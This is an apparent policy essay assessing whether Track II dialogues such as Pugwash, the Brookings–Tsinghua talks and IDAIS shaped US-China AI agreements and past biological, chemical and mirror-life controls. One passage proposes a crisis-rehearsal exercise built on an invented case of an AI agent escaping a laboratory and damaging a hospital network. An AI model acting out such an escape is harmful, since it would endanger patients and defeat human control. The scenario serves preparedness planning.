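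Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Read literally, this goes well beyond the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But "major" could mean almost anything, and neither country has explained how the other could verify its compliance.

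The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication to guard against the security risks of AI and to keep it under human control. That phrase need not have come from IDAIS, since the Chinese government had used it in October 2023, about two weeks before the scientists published their first statement.

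So the presidents discussed AI in November, as promised, and Bessent reported a result. It is less certain that the dialogue itself met. Bessent described an understanding between two presidents and did not mention a session at which specialists compared testing methods. On 23 November Brookings held an online discussion about how the two countries were moving forward with the dialogue and the channel, under the title *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*

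The wider US-China relationship was not improving much. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent abroad. When Bessent praised the military agreement in an interview, he also spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

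### Who deserves credit for the 2024 agreement

The four questions of the influence test give a fairly discouraging answer for the Lima agreement on nuclear weapons.

The United States, Britain and France had already promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the participants in the dialogues didn't invent the idea. Brookings and Tsinghua had discussed AI and national security for five years by the time of the Lima meeting, which gave the American participants plenty of opportunity to explain their country's promise to Chinese experts. If they did, this would resemble the case of missile defence, in which American scientists passed on an argument they had developed at home.

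Nobody has publicly shown who carried the idea to Xi. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, took part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and would have been an obvious messenger. But the United States was also asking China directly. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said publicly that his government would welcome the same promise from China and Russia.

The two governments adopted the idea, but only as a statement by their leaders, with no way to check compliance. They would probably have done so without the dialogues. The American government had asked for the promise, and China gave up little by making it, because no leader wants a computer to decide on nuclear war. That direct request is a simpler explanation than a chain of private conversations.

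The people best placed to claim credit for the Lima agreement have not done so. When Hass asked Edelman on the podcast how he would answer people who doubt that unofficial talks achieve anything, Edelman talked about ideas and deniability and did not mention the agreement. Sun calls the agreement an important foundation for later work but doesn't attribute it to Track II. Discretion might explain their silence, since officials would stop listening to people who boasted of their influence, but the case for influence still lacks first-hand testimony.

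### Where the incident channel came from

The case for the 2026 channel is somewhat better. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Xiao wrote that the two countries could strengthen communication about major AI incidents and discuss how to test models. By November the governments had agreed to set up the channel, and Bessent expected to exchange testing methods. In Venice two years earlier, IDAIS had proposed incident reporting, but through a system run by national safety authorities rather than a line between two capitals.

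In the report published in June, Sun proposed extending the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other powerful strategic weapons, and thought Track II participants could begin by defining which ones. His proposal looks even closer to the agreement on major military actions that Bessent announced five months later.

These similarities are worth following up, but they prove little. An old Pugwash newsletter claimed credit for a Soviet proposal on the basis of a similar match, though the ideas could have travelled in either direction. Incident lines have also been a familiar idea since Washington and Moscow opened their first hotline in 1963, and people asked to reduce the danger of a misunderstanding over AI would readily think of one themselves.

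Bessent appears to have brought the idea into the official talks. Berkowitz reports that he focused on the channel when he met the Chinese officials in New York. It isn't publicly known whether he got the idea from his staff, a company, an expert at Brookings or a history book. If an official remembered reading a proposal from one of the dialogues, this assessment could change considerably.

One of two rival explanations for the timing is alarm over new models, after Mythos's success at finding software flaws in the spring and the break-ins over the summer. The newsletter Geopolitechs asked in a headline whether Mythos was restarting the two countries' talks on AI safety. A government that fears an accidental cyberattack has a reason to want a telephone line, whether or not scientists recommend it.

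The other explanation is trade diplomacy. Leaders who hold several summits in a year need something to announce at each, and an AI dialogue is convenient because it lets them show cooperation without lowering tariffs or allowing more chip exports. If this was the main reason, we would expect trade negotiators to handle the subject and the announcement to contain few details, as happened in September.

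Alarm over new models explains better than the summit calendar why the presidents chose AI, since they could have announced a dialogue on many other subjects. It doesn't explain why they left the word "incident" undefined, which people worried about another break-in would presumably have wanted to settle first. Probably the new models put AI on the agenda, and the summit calendar determined when the presidents made an announcement and how much it contained. The dialogues may have supplied the idea of an incident channel, but there is no evidence that they persuaded either president to want one.

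### The sceptics' case and the reply

The two-year gap in official talks is the strongest evidence for sceptics. According to Xiao, Track II talks between the two countries continued throughout the gap. If they had much influence over governments, official talks should have resumed sooner. The governments returned to the subject only when they had reasons of their own.

Sceptics can also point out that almost everyone who vouches for the dialogues helps to run them or attends them. Guest and colleagues wrote their guide partly as organisers, Zhang's claim about IDAIS came from a convener, and Xiao and Edelman speak for their own dialogue. Even if they are all honest, people who have spent years on a project tend to notice when events go their way, and they seldom hear when an official discards a report.

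The practitioners reply that sceptics expect the wrong thing. Edelman expects a group without official standing to have worked on the details by the time two presidents want to talk, because officials are too busy to do it. He would not expect the group to restart talks that the presidents don't want. He also thinks trust is unnecessary. Brookings and Tsinghua kept talking because the United States and China worry about the same dangers, such as terrorists who use AI to make a biological weapon.

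The September announcement gives this reply some support. The two governments now have a channel and a dialogue, but they have not defined an incident or published an agenda, and specialists from both countries have been discussing these subjects for years. The Geneva meeting also suggests what can happen when officials start with too little preparation. If the negotiators now borrow a definition or a testing method from a dialogue, its organisers will have a much stronger claim.

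Practitioners also argue that officials need practice at talking to each other before a crisis. In *Before the first AI crisis*, an article on the planned line, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, call for "a habit of talking". Experience with other lines supports them. The United States and China had a working telephone line in February 2023, but according to the Pentagon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

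Unofficial participants can't answer that telephone for their governments, but they could rehearse with people who might have to. An organiser could give a Chinese and an American team the same invented incident, such as an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in one country and damages a hospital network in the other. Each team would write the message it would want to send and the message it would hope to receive. Differences between the messages would show what the official channel still has to settle, and neither team would need to reveal anything secret about a real model.

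Present evidence strongly supports the practitioners' claim that dialogues can prepare useful material, but only weakly supports their claim that dialogues have already changed what the two governments do. The evidence for Pugwash's influence on the test ban is better, because historians can identify the meeting, the proposal and the letter in which Khrushchev took up the proposal. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI dialogues, since historians have had sixty years to find documents about Pugwash, while the people who negotiated the channel are still in office.

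To make a dialogue's influence traceable without a sixty-year wait, organisers can write a dated record after each meeting of the proposals and who will take each one to which official. They can leave a sealed copy with a university library or another neutral body. If a government later adopts something similar, an outside researcher can check the record to see whether the dialogue's participants proposed it first, and ask the official where the idea came from. The record should also include proposals that went nowhere, because funders can't judge from successes alone how often the dialogue works.

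The recent talks also suggest which officials belong on that list. Pugwash scientists tried to reach science advisers, foreign ministries and defence departments. But in September 2026 the US Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier responsible for trade settled the AI channel. Scientists who briefed only the State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry might have missed both.

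## Biotechnology as a second test

Biology resembles AI in ways that nuclear physics did not. Many laboratories can do the work, private companies own much of the knowledge, and the dangers range from an accident to a secret weapons programme. Even so, scientists have tried several times since 1959 to restrain parts of the field, and the results help show which of the four conditions a dialogue does not need.

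### From a beach in Dubrovnik to the 1972 convention

In August 1959 Cyrus Eaton paid for 26 people to spend six days in Nova Scotia discussing chemical and biological weapons. The fullest account of what followed is *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime* by Julian Perry Robinson (1998), a British chemist who joined the work in 1968 and so is largely describing his own colleagues. He says the conference was the first of the Cold War to bring together experts from East and West on the subject.

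The Soviet chemist Mikhail Dubinin told the conference that about two milligrams of one type of nerve agent could kill a person through the skin. In the West even the chemical identity of these agents was secret, and the US Army did not publish its own estimate for about 20 years. The participants were pessimistic about a treaty because they thought inspecting for such weapons would be "incomparably more difficult" than inspecting for atomic ones. They recommended that governments renounce using these weapons and stop keeping research in microbiology and toxicology secret.

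The idea of trial inspections came from conversations on the beach during the Dubrovnik conference of 1963. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had spent that summer at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He had also visited an office in Paris whose inspectors checked laboratories in Western Europe for biological weapons work. He and five others proposed trying similar inspections in a few Western, Eastern and neutral countries. A year later Pugwash set up a study group on biological warfare, which had held seven meetings by 1969 with 64 people from 16 countries.

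Many more countries could make biological weapons than nuclear ones, so Pugwash did not leave the subject to Americans and Soviets, as it largely did with missile defence. Perry Robinson thinks that biologists also needed a forum that physicists did not dominate. He finds it astonishing that a Pugwash working group concluded in 1962 that the procedures for eliminating nuclear weapons would work for biological weapons too. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which the Swedish government founded in 1966 with advice from Pugwash, soon took over the trial inspections and paid for research on detecting microbes quickly.

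Pugwash claims much of the credit for the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, making and stockpiling the weapons. British Pugwash (2025) says the convention resulted from close cooperation between Pugwash, the World Health Organization and the British scientist Solly Zuckerman. According to Perry Robinson, Meselson introduced Henry Kissinger to serious thinking about biological arms control in May 1967, when Kissinger was in Mariánské Lázně, Czechoslovakia, for a Pugwash workshop on European security. Two years later Kissinger was President Nixon's national security adviser and, Perry Robinson says, the main influence on Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. The convention followed from that decision.

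This claim does only moderately well on the influence test. Meselson had begun studying the subject at a government agency, and he and Kissinger both taught at Harvard, so they could have had the same conversation at home. Nixon also had other reasons. Pentagon officials doubted that the weapons were useful, and the public had turned against such programmes after a 1968 nerve agent test in Utah apparently killed thousands of sheep.

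Pugwash's contribution in London was also mixed. Britain made a treaty possible by proposing to deal with biological weapons first and leave chemical ones for later, since the United States was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Ministers had heard from SIPRI about its trial inspections, and Pugwash's study group had chosen in 1965 to concentrate on biological weapons. But SIPRI publicly opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons because it feared that this would seem to condone chemical warfare.

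### What the Soviet Union did after signing

The convention has no inspections. The negotiating governments decided around 1971 to do without serious verification, while SIPRI was still running its trials. The Soviet Union signed in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson, who had as much experience of the subject as any American scientist, looked into their account in the 1980s and found it plausible. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city. The team mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

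Meselson's mistake shows how little even an expert can learn from conversation when a government is determined to deceive. The Soviet scientists he talked to may have believed the story themselves. Scientists with access to leaders didn't always urge restraint. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, later a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, used his to argue for applying the new genetics to weapons.

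Inspections might not have exposed the programme. Much of it was hidden in institutes that appeared to be civilian, and the same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. But the story about meat would have been much harder to maintain if foreign inspectors had had the right to visit Sverdlovsk in 1979. Governments began negotiating a system of checks in 1995, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

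### Inspecting chemical companies

Pugwash's later work on chemical weapons is closer to the problem of AI, because companies owned most of the factories that inspectors would need to see. A new study group held 25 meetings between 1974 and 1992, attended by 312 people from 38 countries. It had help from companies such as Shell and Bayer. It organised trial inspections in West Germany, the United States, Sweden, Switzerland and East Germany to find out how inspectors could confirm, without learning a plant's trade secrets, that it was not making nerve agents.

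One method it discussed was to keep accounts of phosphorus, which the main nerve agents contain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pesticide plant buys 1,000 tonnes of phosphorus in a year, and its products and waste contain 980. An inspector can find the missing 20 tonnes from the records, without seeing how the plant makes anything. But sarin is only about 22% phosphorus by weight, so 20 tonnes of phosphorus would be enough for roughly 90 tonnes of sarin. An error of 2% in the accounts could hide a military stockpile, so inspectors would still have to visit.

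The group also studied thiodiglycol, a solvent that textile makers use and that Iraq was buying to make mustard gas. With SIPRI, it traced the chemical's normal production and use worldwide to see which controls would detect its diversion to weapons. Perry Robinson says the results affected the lists of controlled chemicals in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments completed in 1992 and opened for signature in 1993. Negotiators had meanwhile copied the idea of trial inspections and run their own.

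This is better evidence of influence than Pugwash has for the 1972 convention, because the group produced specific methods and the people drafting the treaty attended its workshops. By 1992, members of national negotiating teams outnumbered everyone else there. Governments wanted the treaty mainly for reasons unrelated to Pugwash, including Iraq's use of gas and the end of the Cold War. Perry Robinson accepts that the chemical industry might have joined the talks without Pugwash, but thinks it would have done so later and with more quarrels. This is a fairly modest claim from someone who took part in the work for almost two decades.

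### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, making what is called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried about putting genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten American colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that seemed most dangerous, and as far as anyone knows, everybody complied.

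About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. Ordinary laboratory practice was enough for experiments that moved genes between bacteria that already exchanged them in nature. Riskier work needed sealed cabinets, restricted access and weakened bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory. They ruled out some experiments, such as those with the genes of highly dangerous microbes.

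The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into rules in 1976. For one class of experiments, the rules required that no more than one weakened bacterium in 100 million survive outside the laboratory. The NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978, as experience suggested that most of the work was safer than people had feared. According to ORF Middle East, a think tank, Asilomar also influenced the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide.

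The pause held largely because circumstances favored it, and scientists' virtue had little to do with it. The NIH paid for much of the American work and could withhold grants from anyone who ignored its rules. Few laboratories had the skills to do the experiments, so colleagues would probably have noticed anyone who broke the pause. There was almost no industry to object, since Genentech, the first big company in the field, was founded a year after the meeting. The full pause lasted only about seven months, and most participants expected to resume their experiments afterwards.

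Critics complain that the organisers left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering people. The criticism about weapons is strong, because the Soviet Union was beginning to apply the same techniques in its secret weapons programme. The organisers could reply that 140 people would not have agreed on anything in four days if they had also tried to settle military policy.

The public had little part in the Asilomar meeting, although journalists attended. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held angry hearings about a planned laboratory at Harvard and halted some of the research for several months. A review board of local residents then studied the subject and allowed the work under slightly stricter rules than the NIH's. The board's moderate verdict suggests that the organisers could have included ordinary citizens without losing control of the outcome.

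### Edited babies

In the 2010s CRISPR, a method of changing DNA at a chosen place, raised the new question of whether to make changes in human embryos that later generations could inherit. In December 2015 the US and Chinese scientific academies and Britain's Royal Society held an international summit in Washington. Its organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos in pregnancies until scientists had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate.

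In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The edits did not reproduce the natural variant that protects some people, and there were already safe ways to prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

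The Chinese Academy of Sciences co-hosted the summit, so a lack of Chinese involvement does not explain its failure. Part of the problem was that the phrase "irresponsible until" left each scientist to judge when the conditions had been met. The work was also cheap. He Jiankui needed a fertility clinic, some willing couples and materials that any molecular biology laboratory could buy, so no funder was in a position to stop him. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already prohibited what he did but set no clear penalty.

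Several American scientists had known about his plans, and at least one had known about the pregnancy. Some told him they disapproved, but none spoke out publicly. The summit had given them nowhere to report him. Organisers who want scientists to observe a limit should therefore say who will receive reports of a breach and what that person will do with them.

### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. Mirror life would consist of organisms with every such molecule reversed. Nobody has made one, and they could not evolve from existing life because all its molecules would have to reverse at once.

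A 1992 letter in the journal *Science*, quoted by Smith (2025) in *Opening remarks* to a workshop, warned that mirror life would be immune to attack by normal life. For years, this immunity seemed more like an advantage. *Regenesis*, a book by the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis, presented mirror life as a self-contained system that would not affect other organisms, according to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*.

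In December 2024 Church and 37 other scientists argued in Science that nobody should create mirror life (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They included specialists in immunology, ecology and synthetic biology, two Nobel laureates, and several researchers based in China. Some of the group had hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves, and most were at first sceptical of the danger.

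The argument starts with the immune system, which recognises microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. To make antibodies, the body usually cuts up a microbe's proteins and displays the pieces to immune cells. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system normally kills them. Mirror bacteria might survive and multiply, and they would not need any special ability to cause disease.

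Mirror bacteria could also spread outdoors. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. They would have more trouble finding food, because much of what bacteria eat is left- or right-handed. But some nutrients have no handedness, and *E. coli* can grow well on those alone. Adamala and colleagues therefore cannot rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

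The precautions from Asilomar would not be enough for mirror bacteria. Scientists could make the bacteria dependent on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but some would mutate and no longer need it. A litre of dense culture can hold about a trillion bacteria, so even the NIH's old standard of one survivor in 100 million would leave 10,000 alive. Ordinary weakened bacteria still face predators and immune systems if they escape, but these might not stop mirror bacteria. Once a safe version existed, someone else could also remove its safeguards fairly easily.

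Adamala and colleagues recommend that nobody do research aimed at creating mirror organisms and that funders refuse to pay for it. They would also forbid making a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins. They suggest monitoring sales of the components of mirror DNA. They want no new limits on single mirror molecules, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

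The argument's main weakness is that nobody can test it fully without making the organism. According to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*, experts at a British government meeting in January 2025 noted that many of the risks would remain unclear unless mirror life were created. Laboratories can test how immune cells react to single mirror proteins, but they cannot show how a whole mirror bacterium would fare in a forest. The case for a ban rests on how bad and irreversible the outcome might be, and on how little anyone would lose by never making the organism.

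### Meetings and policy since the warning

Scientists met to discuss mirror life in Paris, Manchester, Tokyo and Washington in 2025. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, set up by some of the people who wrote the warning, sponsored many of these meetings. It asked the US National Academies to hold their workshop, according to the workshop proceedings. The fund also provides the secretariat for an international policy group, described in the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. One of the group's four chairs, Chenli Liu, helped write the warning and heads a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shenzhen.

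The number of meetings therefore overstates how widely the concern has spread on its own. *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), from the Geneva foundation GESDA, notes that public agencies in the United States, China and Europe funded early mirror biology, while existential-risk philanthropies have funded much of the effort to warn about it. But bodies with no obvious stake have agreed with the warning. Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the recommendations in September 2025, and the UN secretary-general's scientific advisory board has called mirror life a potentially catastrophic threat.

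Unofficial (Track II) talks on biosecurity between the United States and China have also produced a clear position. In a joint statement, the American nonprofit NTI and the Chinese arms control association CACDA (2026) reaffirmed the view that mirror organisms "should never be created" and asked for national and international rules, according to the newsletter GCBR Organization Updates (2026). The newsletter also reports that the British government has promised to work on the risks, including through international discussions.

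These are still only statements and promises. The 1972 convention would cover mirror bacteria made as a weapon, but no treaty forbids making them for research. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, then regulating the key technologies. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported in November that scientists may now be able to identify mirror life. A detector would help expose a secret project or an escape, but it could not reverse an escape once the bacteria had spread.

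Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, found no group known to be trying to build a mirror organism, and experts he cites think building one would take another 10 to 30 years. On the influence test, the scientists clearly worked out the case against mirror life themselves and took it to governments and funders. They also seem to have made a difference, because the 1992 letter had led to almost nothing. The claim is weakest on adoption, since no government has yet had to give up anything it wanted.

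### Why an early warning is easier to act on

Mirror life suits scientists' diplomacy partly because no company sells it, so nobody loses customers by not developing it, whereas an AI developer that held back might. Chemists can already make the useful mirror molecules without mirror organisms. Armed forces have little reason to want an organism that would attack their own country's crops and soldiers. The researchers who stopped trying to create mirror life lost an interesting project but kept their careers.

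Scientists also have more time to address mirror organisms than AI. A dialogue that meets twice a year could hold at least 20 meetings before anyone can build a mirror organism, whereas a dangerous AI ability can spread between two meetings.

Agreement will become harder as the science advances. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, would be a cheap way to make mirror drugs, but it is also one of the most important missing parts of a mirror cell. Biologists already disagree about whether the limit should come before or after such steps. In September 2025 the biochemist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror enzymes, published a commentary in *Nature* on whether mirror-image molecular biology should stop. *Mirror Life* (2025) links the commentary to this wider dispute over limits.

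If companies come to depend on mirror ribosomes before governments set a limit, the companies will resist it much as AI companies resist delays. At the Geneva event, Adam Day of the United Nations University said that regulators often give technologies serious attention only after markets depend on them. Scientists who want a limit on mirror ribosomes should therefore settle it in the next few years. In AI, the nearest equivalent would be a limit on a kind of system that no company has yet built or promised to investors.

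### The four conditions in biology

| Case | Small expert community | Knowledge held by governments | Two blocs | One identifiable threat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Treaty without inspections; Soviet Union cheated |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Partly | Shared with companies | Partly | Yes | Treaty with inspections |
| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Yes | No | No | Mostly | Pause held; rules followed |
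| Embryo editing, 2015 | No | No | No | Partly | One scientist ignored the statement within three years |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Yes, for now | No | No | Yes | No known attempts; no binding rules |

Government control of the knowledge looks like the least important condition. Governments held most of the secrets about biological weapons, and the Soviet government used that secrecy to cheat. Companies held much of the knowledge about chemicals, but negotiators still obtained a treaty with inspections by involving them. Two blocs don't seem necessary either, since the pause on recombinant DNA did not depend on an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union.

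A small community and a single threat fit the results better. The embryo editing summit had neither, because thousands of people could use CRISPR and participants worried about both medical safety and the ethics of changing future generations. Five cases can't prove much, especially when the mirror life case is unfinished and researchers gave up much more by holding back in some cases than in others.

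The table also leaves out whether anyone could withhold the money or materials that the dangerous work required, which may matter more than any of the four conditions. The NIH could withhold grants, and chemical inspectors can track a few controlled ingredients. Suppliers could refuse to sell the components of a mirror genome. Nobody could have stopped He Jiankui this way, because he could easily have found another source for anything he was refused. For frontier AI, the closest equivalent is restricting the supply of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, but this gives no control over models that developers have already published.
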